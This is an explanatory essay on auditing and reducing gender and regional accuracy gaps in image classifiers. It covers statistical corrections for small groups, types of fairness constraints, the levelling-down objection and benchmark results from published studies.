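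If a company has to act only when a gap is statistically significant, it benefits from testing on few women. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness measures, based on hypothesis tests, that encourage developers to collect more data. One way to encourage this is to require the company to show that the gap is below some limit, which is harder with a small sample.

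### Searching many groups

Comparing more groups makes the worst one look worse. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst, are too high on average. In one of their simulations, a model has a true accuracy of 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people. Chance alone gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of 5.7 points and typically puts the best and worst groups about 28 points apart.

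For the variance of accuracy across $K$ groups, the size of the exaggeration is known:

$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s accuracy. Auditors can estimate the last term and subtract it. Lum and colleagues extended this correction to confidence intervals and tried it on a model that predicts who earns over $50,000. Without the correction, the model's success rate appeared to differ significantly by race and by age. With the correction, there might have been no difference at all.

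The accuracy gap between groups can seem to grow just because an auditor divides people into smaller groups or uses fewer pictures. To measure how the gap has changed, the auditor needs to test both versions of a model on the same groups and, if possible, the same pictures.

The score for the worst group that Aslam and colleagues found on UTKFace should also be read with caution. They left out groups below a minimum size but don't state that size or give confidence intervals. The published score of 65.91% matches 29 correct answers out of 44, so the group may have contained only 44 pictures, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 78%. If a model had a true accuracy of 92.3% on each of 100 groups of that size, the worst group would typically score about 82% by chance. Chance could therefore easily produce a gap of 10 points, but is very unlikely to produce one of 26. The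 model almost certainly does worse on this group, though the true gap is probably smaller than the published one.

Auditors can also correct for the number of groups they test. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) examined COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. The paper divided 6,781 people into 58 overlapping groups by race, gender and age. If the program treated everyone alike and the 58 tests were independent, testing each group at a 0.05 threshold would produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time.

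Cherian and Candès's method redraws the data at random many times to see how much the groups' figures vary together. Auditors can use it to certify that a model works well enough, with limits that hold for all groups at once, typically with 95% confidence. They can also use it to flag problems under a looser guarantee, such as that on average no more than 10% of the flags are false. Cherian and Candès consider the looser guarantee reasonable because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying a model as fair.

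### Borrowing information from related groups

Estimates for small groups can also be improved without new data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 5,000 patients, including 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and 6 Hispanic women over 80. Six patients provide very little information on their own, but the results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80 can all inform the estimate.

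Their method predicts each group's score from its characteristics. Let $Z_a$ be the measured score of group $a$, $\sigma_a^2$ its sampling variance, and $\phi_{aj}$ the group's characteristics, such as 1 for "woman" and 0 otherwise. The estimate is $\hat\mu_a = \theta_0 + \sum_j \theta_j \phi_{aj}$, and a computer chooses the numbers $\theta$ to minimise

$$\sum_a \frac{(\hat\mu_a - Z_a)^2}{\sigma_a^2} + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j| .$$

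The first part keeps the estimates close to the measured scores, especially for large groups, whose scores are more reliable. The second part penalises differences between groups. Membership of the exact group is one of the characteristics, so with $\lambda = 0$ every estimate equals the measured score. With a very large $\lambda$, every group gets the same estimate. The researchers chose the value of $\lambda$ that best predicted data they had held back.

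In tests on the patient data, the estimates were much more accurate than the measured scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older statistical methods gave similarly accurate estimates, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them.

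For sports, the same approach could estimate a model's success rate on women playing handball from a few pictures of them, plus pictures of men playing handball and women playing other sports. But it pulls the estimates for unusual groups toward the average. If a model failed only on women's handball, the estimate would understate the failure, so auditors should publish the measured scores as well. The method also still needs testing on pictures, because the researchers tried it only on hospital records and speech recognition.

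The speech data contained 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers, and recordings of the same person tend to produce similar errors. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, the combined effect of race and gender seemed larger than the sum of their separate effects. The evidence for this disappeared when they averaged each speaker's recordings first. Sports photographs have the same problem if many come from one match or show one athlete, and treating them as independent makes the margins of error too narrow.

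### What a report should contain

A short report can show a change in the gap. The most useful entries are the numbers of successes and failures for each group before and after the change, because readers can use them to calculate the gap on any scale. Dogan and colleagues published these numbers for sports. The table lists what else readers would need to judge the change.

| | Photographs | Generated pictures |
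|---|---|---|
| Men recognised | 2,277 of 3,223 (70.7% ± 1.6) | 2,408 of 2,865 (84.0% ± 1.3) |
| Women recognised | 220 of 330 (66.7% ± 5.1) | 538 of 711 (75.7% ± 3.2) |
| Overall success rate at the original shares | 70.3% | 83.3% |
| Gender gap, with 95% interval | 4.0 points (−1.3 to 9.3) | 8.4 points (5.0 to 11.8) |
| Change in the gap, with 95% interval | | +4.4 points (−1.9 to 10.7) |
| Smallest change the test could reliably detect | | About 9 points |
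| False alarms for men and for women | Not published | Not published |

The report should also state who assigned the gender labels and how. It should list every category and group the researchers examined, so that readers can tell whether a gap was the only one checked or the largest of fifty. If both versions of a model are tested on the same pictures, the report should give the number that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, separately for men and women. If the pictures change, it should also compare the groups on similar pictures, because we can't always expect the groups to score equally.

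Few developers publish this much, even in medicine. According to a review that Bissoto and colleagues cite, fewer than 4% of the AI medical devices approved in the United States come with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% with results by age.

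## What fairness constraints change and what they cost

Dogan and colleagues concluded that optimising for performance without explicit fairness constraints does not guarantee equitable outcomes. It does not follow that adding a constraint would guarantee them. There are several kinds of constraint, and switching from one to another can produce a very different model.

### Four objectives and one list of models

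Average-loss training minimises $\sum_k \alpha_k R_k(\theta)$, the groups' mean losses weighted by their shares of the pictures, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers. Developers who care about the gap can put a cap on it. They then minimise the same sum, but consider only models that satisfy

$$\lvert R_w(\theta) - R_m(\theta) \rvert \le c .$$

Or they can allow any gap and charge for it, by minimising

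$$\sum_k \alpha_k R_k(\theta) + \lambda\, \lvert R_w(\theta) - R_m(\theta) \rvert ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much each point of gap costs. Or they can ignore both the average and the gap and minimise $\max_k R_k(\theta)$, the loss of whichever group does worst.

Suppose a company tests four finished classifiers on 1,000 pictures, 800 of men and 200 of women. The last column shows the penalised objective with $\lambda = 0.2$, which is the overall error rate plus 0.2 times the gap.

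| Model | Men's accuracy | Women's accuracy | Gender gap (points) | Overall accuracy | Error plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 15 | 92.0% | 11.0 |
| B | 93% | 84% | 9 | 91.2% | 10.6 |
| C | 91% | 85% | 6 | 89.8% | 11.4 |
| D | 84% | 80% | 4 | 83.2% | 17.6 |

The company will choose A if it minimises average error, B if it applies the penalty, and C if it looks only at the worst group. With a cap of 5 points, only D qualifies, although it is no better than A for women and much worse for men.

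These choices depend heavily on the numbers the company picks, and the mathematics doesn't determine which numbers are right. If the company raised the cap from 5 points to 6, it would choose C instead of D, and overall accuracy would be 6.6 points higher. With the penalty, it would choose A if $\lambda$ is below 0.13, B from 0.13 to 0.47, C from 0.47 to 3.3, and D above that.

### What each objective needs

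Average-loss training needs only pictures and their category labels. The other three also need a group label for each person, at least in the pictures on which developers enforce the constraint. For gender, these labels record perceived gender and include the errors that annotators and software make. Nobody can label hundreds of millions of web pictures by hand, so a developer who wants to constrain a large vision-language model has to use software labels or enforce the constraint on a smaller collection. A constraint on men and women also doesn't protect a group that nobody labelled, such as women photographed in bad light.

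A cap or a penalty also needs a stand-in for the gap. Training works by making small adjustments and checking whether the loss falls, but a success rate is a count, and most small adjustments don't change any answers. Developers therefore use the model's confidence instead. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, studied a penalty of this kind:

$$\left( \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i \in \text{group 1}} \sigma(f(x_i)) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i \in \text{group 0}} \sigma(f(x_i)) \right)^2 ,$$

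where $\sigma(f(x_i))$ is the network's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the label applies to picture $i$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the groups. It penalises a difference in how often the two groups get the label (demographic parity). To penalise a gap in success rates, developers would average only over pictures to which the label really applies.

### Constraints that hold only in training

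A model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training pictures but violate it on new ones. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, treat this as ordinary overfitting, in which the model learns quirks of particular examples, including some that happen to make the gap between groups look small. They expect slight violations on new data.

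For large image networks, the violation can be substantial. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that such networks often classify nearly all their training pictures correctly. A network with no training errors has no gap between groups in training, incurs no penalty, and has an error rate of zero for its worst group. It therefore meets all four objectives in training, and the constraint has nothing left to correct, however badly the network does on new pictures of women.

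They put this in terms of the decomposition of error into noise, bias and variance. Most image collections give each picture one fixed label, which removes the noise, and a large enough network can fit any labels, which removes the bias. The gap on new pictures is then roughly

$$\lvert V_w - V_m \rvert ,$$

the difference in how well the network generalises from limited data about each group. The training set contains no information about that difference.

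In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found that minimising the worst group's training loss was not enough on its own with large networks. When they also kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by ending training early or penalising large weights more strongly, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, and average accuracy stayed high.

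Cotter and colleagues instead describe training as a game between two players that use separate data. One player adjusts the model on the training set. The other sets the weight of the penalty according to whether the model meets the constraint on a validation set. Because the second player controls only a few numbers, there is much less room to overfit. Cotter and colleagues say this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

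The validation set also has to be large enough to measure the gender gap precisely. With a set the size of the PHASE sports photographs, which has 330 women, a developer can measure the gap only to within about 5 points either way. A developer who used such a set to enforce a 5-point cap on the gap would often reject models that met the cap and accept models that exceeded it.

### Fair networks that sort people by gender

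A network can satisfy a fairness constraint by classifying people as men or women and applying different standards to each group. Lohaus and colleagues looked for this in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. They took nine labelled attributes, such as "smiling", "young" and "male", and paired them in all 72 possible ways, with one as the label to predict and the other as the group to protect. For each pair, they trained networks with twelve strengths of the fairness penalty. They then froze each network and tested how accurately a simple classifier could predict the protected group from its last layer.

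A stronger fairness penalty went with more accurate recovery of the group in 71 of the 72 cases, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the label was "attractive" and the group was gender, the accuracy of recovering gender rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

That a network's last layer reveals gender doesn't prove that its decisions depend on gender. So Lohaus and colleagues built a network that uses gender openly. It has two outputs, $f(x)$ for the label and $g(x)$ for the person's gender, which they combined after training:

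$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\, g(x) + a_2 .$$

This amounts to giving men and women different cutoffs. On some tasks, the resulting decisions closely matched those of the penalised networks, which suggests that those networks do much the same thing less visibly. The researchers could also identify people who would have received a positive decision if they had appeared to be the other gender.

They argue that this is probably unlawful in many settings in the United States, where an employer may not use different cutoff scores for men and women on an employment test, even to correct an imbalance. EU law is more flexible. The legal argument matters more for a hiring program than for a photo archive.

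The experiment used demographic parity, which would be the wrong target for sports because even a perfect classifier would violate it on PHASE. A constraint on success rates might have the opposite effect on how a network uses gender. In the earlier worked example, the classifier needed much stronger evidence to label a woman's picture "sports" than a man's. The evidence was equally clear for both, so equal success rates would require equal thresholds, and the network would have to stop using gender. But if photographers stood further away from women, making the evidence less clear, equal success rates would require a lower threshold for women's pictures, and distinguishing them from men's would help the network meet the constraint.

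### The levelling-down objection

Model D closes most of the gap by making the classifier worse for men. Compared with A, it misclassifies 88 more of the 800 men and exactly as many of the women. Someone who thinks D is a step backwards can argue as follows:

1. A constraint on the gap depends only on the difference between the groups' results, whatever their level.
2. Developers can therefore meet it by making results worse for men and no better for women.
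3. A change that harms some people and benefits nobody is not an improvement.
4. So a model that meets the constraint may be no improvement on one that doesn't.

Philosophers made this objection to egalitarianism long before anyone applied it to classifiers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces it to Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, by Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, applies it most fully to machine learning.

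The first two steps follow from the definition of a gap, but they show only that levelling down is possible. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why it is also likely. Developers usually want the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint. Changing the answers in which the model was least confident reduces accuracy least, because many of them were wrong anyway, and both groups have some. The most accurate way to equalise success rates is therefore to accept some women the model narrowly rejected and reject some men it narrowly accepted. Closing the gap only by accepting more women would mean overruling rejections in which the model was more confident.

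A hypothetical program that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can reclassify Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when the false alarms become too many, the developers can still close it by reclassifying white patients whose risk is uncertain as low risk. More white patients then go undiagnosed, and no Black patient benefits.

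Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data. The disadvantaged group's results rose, while the advantaged group's fell. The researchers concede that this does not show whether the losses were avoidable.

Zietlow and colleagues trained networks to recognise 13 attributes in CelebA using a range of published fairness methods, and compared each with an unconstrained network. Every method except their own lowered accuracy for both men and women, and the gap shrank because the better-served group lost more. Their explanation is that most of these methods do not use held-out pictures, so they cannot shift errors from one group to another in a controlled way. The methods can still close the gap by making a network worse overall, because a network that answers at random is equally accurate for everyone.

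Most of the dispute is about the third step. A strict egalitarian thinks equality is good in itself, and so thinks D is better than A in at least that respect. But few people think only equality matters, and someone who also values accurate recognition can accept that D is more equal and still prefer A.

Levelling down can also have indirect benefits. In 2004, officials in Benton County, Oregon, faced a lawsuit against same-sex marriages and suspended all marriage licences until the courts had ruled, intending to hasten equal treatment. A developer who withholds or degrades a model until it works for women could have a similar aim. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such cases in principle but say that people who build fair classifiers rarely offer this justification. They also cite Jackson, Mississippi, which treated everyone equally by closing its public swimming pools rather than integrating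 them.

They think levelling down is easier to justify when the groups compete for something scarce. Recognition usually isn't scarce, since labelling a man's picture correctly takes nothing from women, but places near the top of search results are. If a picture editor looks only at the first 50 results for "sports", better recognition of men can push women out of those results, so making it worse can bring women back. In that product the third step doesn't apply to D, because women do gain from it.

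### Targets that rule out levelling down

Many of the replies grant the objection and propose a different constraint. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) measures unfairness along the Pareto front, the set of models where no group's loss can fall unless another's rises. D is not on the front, because A is better for men and equal for women. Of the remaining three models, C has the smallest gap.

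Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates. A developer decides that every group must reach, say, 84%, then picks the most accurate model that meets this condition, which here is B. Making men worse off never helps to meet a minimum for women. On income data, the researchers raised the rate of positive decisions for women to match the rate for men, without lowering the men's. This usually reduces overall accuracy more than an ordinary constraint that leaves the same gap, because it rules out the way of closing the gap that loses the least accuracy.

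It also matters which rate gets the minimum. Because success rates ignore false alarms, Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by worst-group accuracy instead.

One method tries to raise accuracy for the worst-performing group by using an image generator to blend existing training faces that share a label, making extra faces for whichever group is doing worst on held-out pictures. With 10,000 real training pictures and results averaged over 32 attributes, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.68% to 85.93% and overall accuracy from 89.41% to 89.57%, but the gap in success rates between men and women grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. The accuracy gains are small, and whether the method worked depends on whether models are judged by worst-group accuracy or by the gap.

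Dividing each gender into people with and without the attribute changed the result. A network that misses many of the women with an attribute can no longer make up for those errors by being right about the women without it. With 160,000 pictures, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1% and the success-rate gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Worst-group accuracy can mislead when a method changes how readily a model gives a label. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested a method that adjusts decisions after training. On average, the method lowered accuracy for the worst combination of characteristics by 13.3 points, but the loss was only 3.2 points when measured by balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rate and the rate of correct rejections.

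A stricter rule is to forbid any loss at all. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, write this "no-harm" condition as

$$R_k(\theta) \le R_k(\theta_{\text{avg}}) \quad \text{for every group } k,$$

where $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ is the model from average-loss training. It rules out D, but it rules out B and C as well, since both are slightly worse for men than A. A company that followed it could not accept a loss of 2 points for men in return for a gain of 4 points for women. If A were the product already in use, some people would find that reasonable. If nobody had released anything yet, it is hard to see why men should be entitled to A's results just because average-loss training happened to produce them.

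### Changing the data instead

Some of the largest reductions in gaps came from ordinary training on different pictures, with no fairness term. Richards and colleagues surveyed 98 models on household objects, then retrained only the last layer of one of them, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The last layer turns the network's internal description of a picture into a category. They retrained it on the training part of DollarStreet, whose photographs come from households in 54 countries.

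| Test collection | Average accuracy, before → after | Largest regional gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 23.5% → 76.8% | 17.1 → 5.5 points |
| GeoDE | 65.4% → 77.0% | 4.9 → 1.6 points |

The gaps on DollarStreet and GeoDE both shrank by about two-thirds, and accuracy rose. The DollarStreet improvement is partly because the layer was retrained on pictures from the same collection with the same categories. GeoDE is the better test because Richards and colleagues used none of its pictures in retraining.

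Higher accuracy alone would not have closed the DollarStreet gap. If Europe's odds advantage over Africa had stayed the same, the gap would still have been about 17 points at the new level of accuracy, based on the earlier rough guess about where the two regions started. The new pictures must therefore have improved accuracy more for African households than for European ones, even when measured in log odds.

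Wang and Russakovsky (2023) tried something similar with gender in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They fine-tuned general-purpose networks to recognise attributes such as bags under the eyes, using data arranged so that women were only 20% of the people with the attribute. A network called MoCo, fine-tuned on 1,024 such pictures, wrongly reported bags under men's eyes far more often than under women's. The researchers then changed the gender mix in the fine-tuning pictures but not the test pictures.

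| Women's share of fine-tuning pictures with the attribute | AUC | Men's false alarm rate minus women's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (same as the test) | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

A modest change cut the gap by two-fifths with no measurable loss in performance, and a larger one nearly removed it with a small loss. The network ranked pictures with the attribute above those without it equally well in the 20% and 30% cases, so the extra false alarms on men did not improve its ranking. The effect was weaker when the researchers reweighted existing pictures instead of collecting new ones. A shift to 40% cut the gap from 45 to 17 points, and AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.86.

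For chairs in COCO, another pretrained network's AUC stayed at 0.84 when the women's share rose from 20% to 40%, and the false alarm gap fell from 2.4 to 0.2 points. The gap was already small, and the trends in COCO were less regular than in CelebA.

These results show that a good mix exists, but a developer needs gender labels and held-out pictures to find it, as with a constraint. The study measured false alarms, whereas the sports gap consists of missed athletes. Adding more pictures of women playing sport to the fine-tuning data might reduce both errors, since a network that expects athletes to be men will tend to make both.

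Wang and Russakovsky got a similar result for objects. They fine-tuned a network on 128 pictures, 90% from COCO, which mostly shows richer countries, and 10% from DollarStreet. Its top five predictions included the right answer for 8.4% of DollarStreet test pictures. Raising DollarStreet's share to 20%, about 13 more pictures, increased this to 21.7%. A network pretrained on a geographically diverse collection but fine-tuned on the original mix reached only 13.1%.

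### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

One argument that fairness must reduce accuracy is that a constraint removes some models from consideration, and the best remaining model can't be more accurate than the best in the original set. The loss can be substantial, as it was when the cap forced the company to choose D.

Some loss of accuracy can also be unavoidable in principle. In the earlier example of a classifier that used gender as evidence, equalizing success rates meant giving up that evidence, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points. More informative pictures might make up that loss, but a better algorithm would not.

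The argument depends on the assumption that developers would otherwise have found the most accurate model, which they rarely do. Their data are limited, they try only some of the possible settings, and they judge the result on new pictures, where the model with the lowest training loss may not be the best. Smith and colleagues note that researchers have improved accuracy and fairness at once on various tasks by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. Developers who choose settings by accuracy alone can also miss fairer ones that are nearly as accurate, as the experiments with weight decay suggested.

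Tan and colleagues compared 13 methods against average-loss training on seven image collections, using more than 10,000 hours of computing on AI chips. They tuned every method separately for each collection, including average-loss training, which researchers promoting a new method often tune poorly. The table shows the three collections in which the groups were men and women. Each cell gives overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between the groups.

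| Training | CelebA (wavy hair) | FairFace (ethnicity) | Facet (visible face) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 86.57 / 83.76 / 6.76 | 66.76 / 66.34 / 0.87 | 67.55 / 64.25 / 4.31 |
| Penalty on the gap | 85.62 / 83.17 / 5.90 | 65.02 / 64.12 / 1.92 | 67.01 / 62.22 / 6.26 |
| Worst group's loss | 86.12 / 83.50 / 6.31 | 65.51 / 65.22 / 0.60 | 67.20 / 64.07 / 4.08 |
| Average loss with altered pictures | 86.72 / 83.89 / 6.80 | 68.37 / 67.69 / 1.44 | 67.83 / 64.94 / 3.78 |

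The penalty lowered overall accuracy in all three collections and narrowed the accuracy gap in only one. In Facet it widened that gap by almost 2 points, although it improved the benchmark's score for equalized odds, which compares the groups' success rates and false alarm rates. Minimising the worst group's loss narrowed the gap in all three collections but lowered the worst group's accuracy each time. In five of the seven collections, both methods left both groups worse off on the test pictures.

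The last row shows RandAugment, a standard technique that randomly distorts training pictures, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, without considering groups. It raised overall performance in all seven collections and did not lower the worst group's performance in any of them. Tan and colleagues recommend trying it before any specialised fairness method. They also say it consistently improves parity, which is true of the worst group's results but not of the gap. In their main table, the gap widened in five of the seven collections, by between 0.04 and 0.88 points. Changes this small may be due to chance, but they follow the same pattern as the sports result, where both groups did better and the gap widened slightly.

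Some specialised methods did well. One that trains a network to hide the group from an adversary raised accuracy in Facet from 67.6% to 70.7% and narrowed the gap from 4.3 to 2.8 points, though it did less well on other collections. No method was best on every collection. Many scored well on Waterbirds, where the groups are backgrounds instead of people. Tan and colleagues warn that success there may be weak evidence about gaps between social groups.

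Tan and colleagues also tested the last-layer method that Richards and colleagues had used. It helped both groups on the validation pictures in all seven collections, but it did so on the test pictures in only two. A likely reason for the difference is that Richards and colleagues brought in photographs of a kind their network had seldom seen, whereas the benchmark used only pictures from within each collection.

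Average-loss training had one advantage in this comparison. Tan and colleagues trained many networks on average loss, then used group labels to choose the one whose accuracies for the two groups came closest to the best that any of these networks had achieved for each. Fairness was therefore a criterion in selecting the baseline, although its training had no fairness term, so its strong results are not evidence that developers can ignore groups altogether.

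Larger models did not consistently narrow the gap either. The benchmark included three sizes of LLaVA-1.6, from the same family as the model in the sports experiment. Averaged over five collections, accuracy rose from 68.2% for the smallest to 70.8% for the largest, while the gap grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points, even though accuracy for the worst group rose slightly. Much of the wider gap came from wavy hair, where the largest model answered a yes-or-no question correctly only 45% of the time. In other model families, the gap showed no clear pattern as size increased.

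*FairSelect* (2026) reports similar results outside photography, on synthetic and clinical data. Using a single fairness method improved fairness in only a minority of runs, and in many it had no effect or widened gaps between subgroups. Combining methods sometimes worked better.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A gap can narrow without a fairness constraint. Richards and colleagues cut theirs by two-thirds with ordinary training on more representative pictures. Adding a constraint to training also doesn't guarantee a narrower gap, because the network can satisfy it on pictures it has memorised but not on new ones, or satisfy it for one kind of gap while another grows.

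Dogan and colleagues are right in a narrower sense. Better data and tuning tend to help, but developers who use them without checking the gap can't be sure how large it is. Requiring the finished model to meet a limit on held-out pictures gives some assurance, within the margin of error and for people photographed in similar ways. Developers would check the model against the limit before release, but could use any method to meet it. For a chain of models like the one in the 2026 experiment, they would have to check the output of the whole chain, because a constraint on LLaVA's training would not control what Stable Diffusion draws.

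An inspector would still have to decide whether to limit the gap between genders or set a minimum success rate for each, because the two rules can give opposite results. If the gap can be at most 5 points, LLaVA's sports result passes on the photographs, where the gap was 4.0 points, and fails on the generated pictures, where it was 8.4. If the success rate must be at least 70% for each gender, the result fails on the photographs, where LLaVA recognised 66.7% of the women, and passes on the generated pictures, where it recognised 75.7%.
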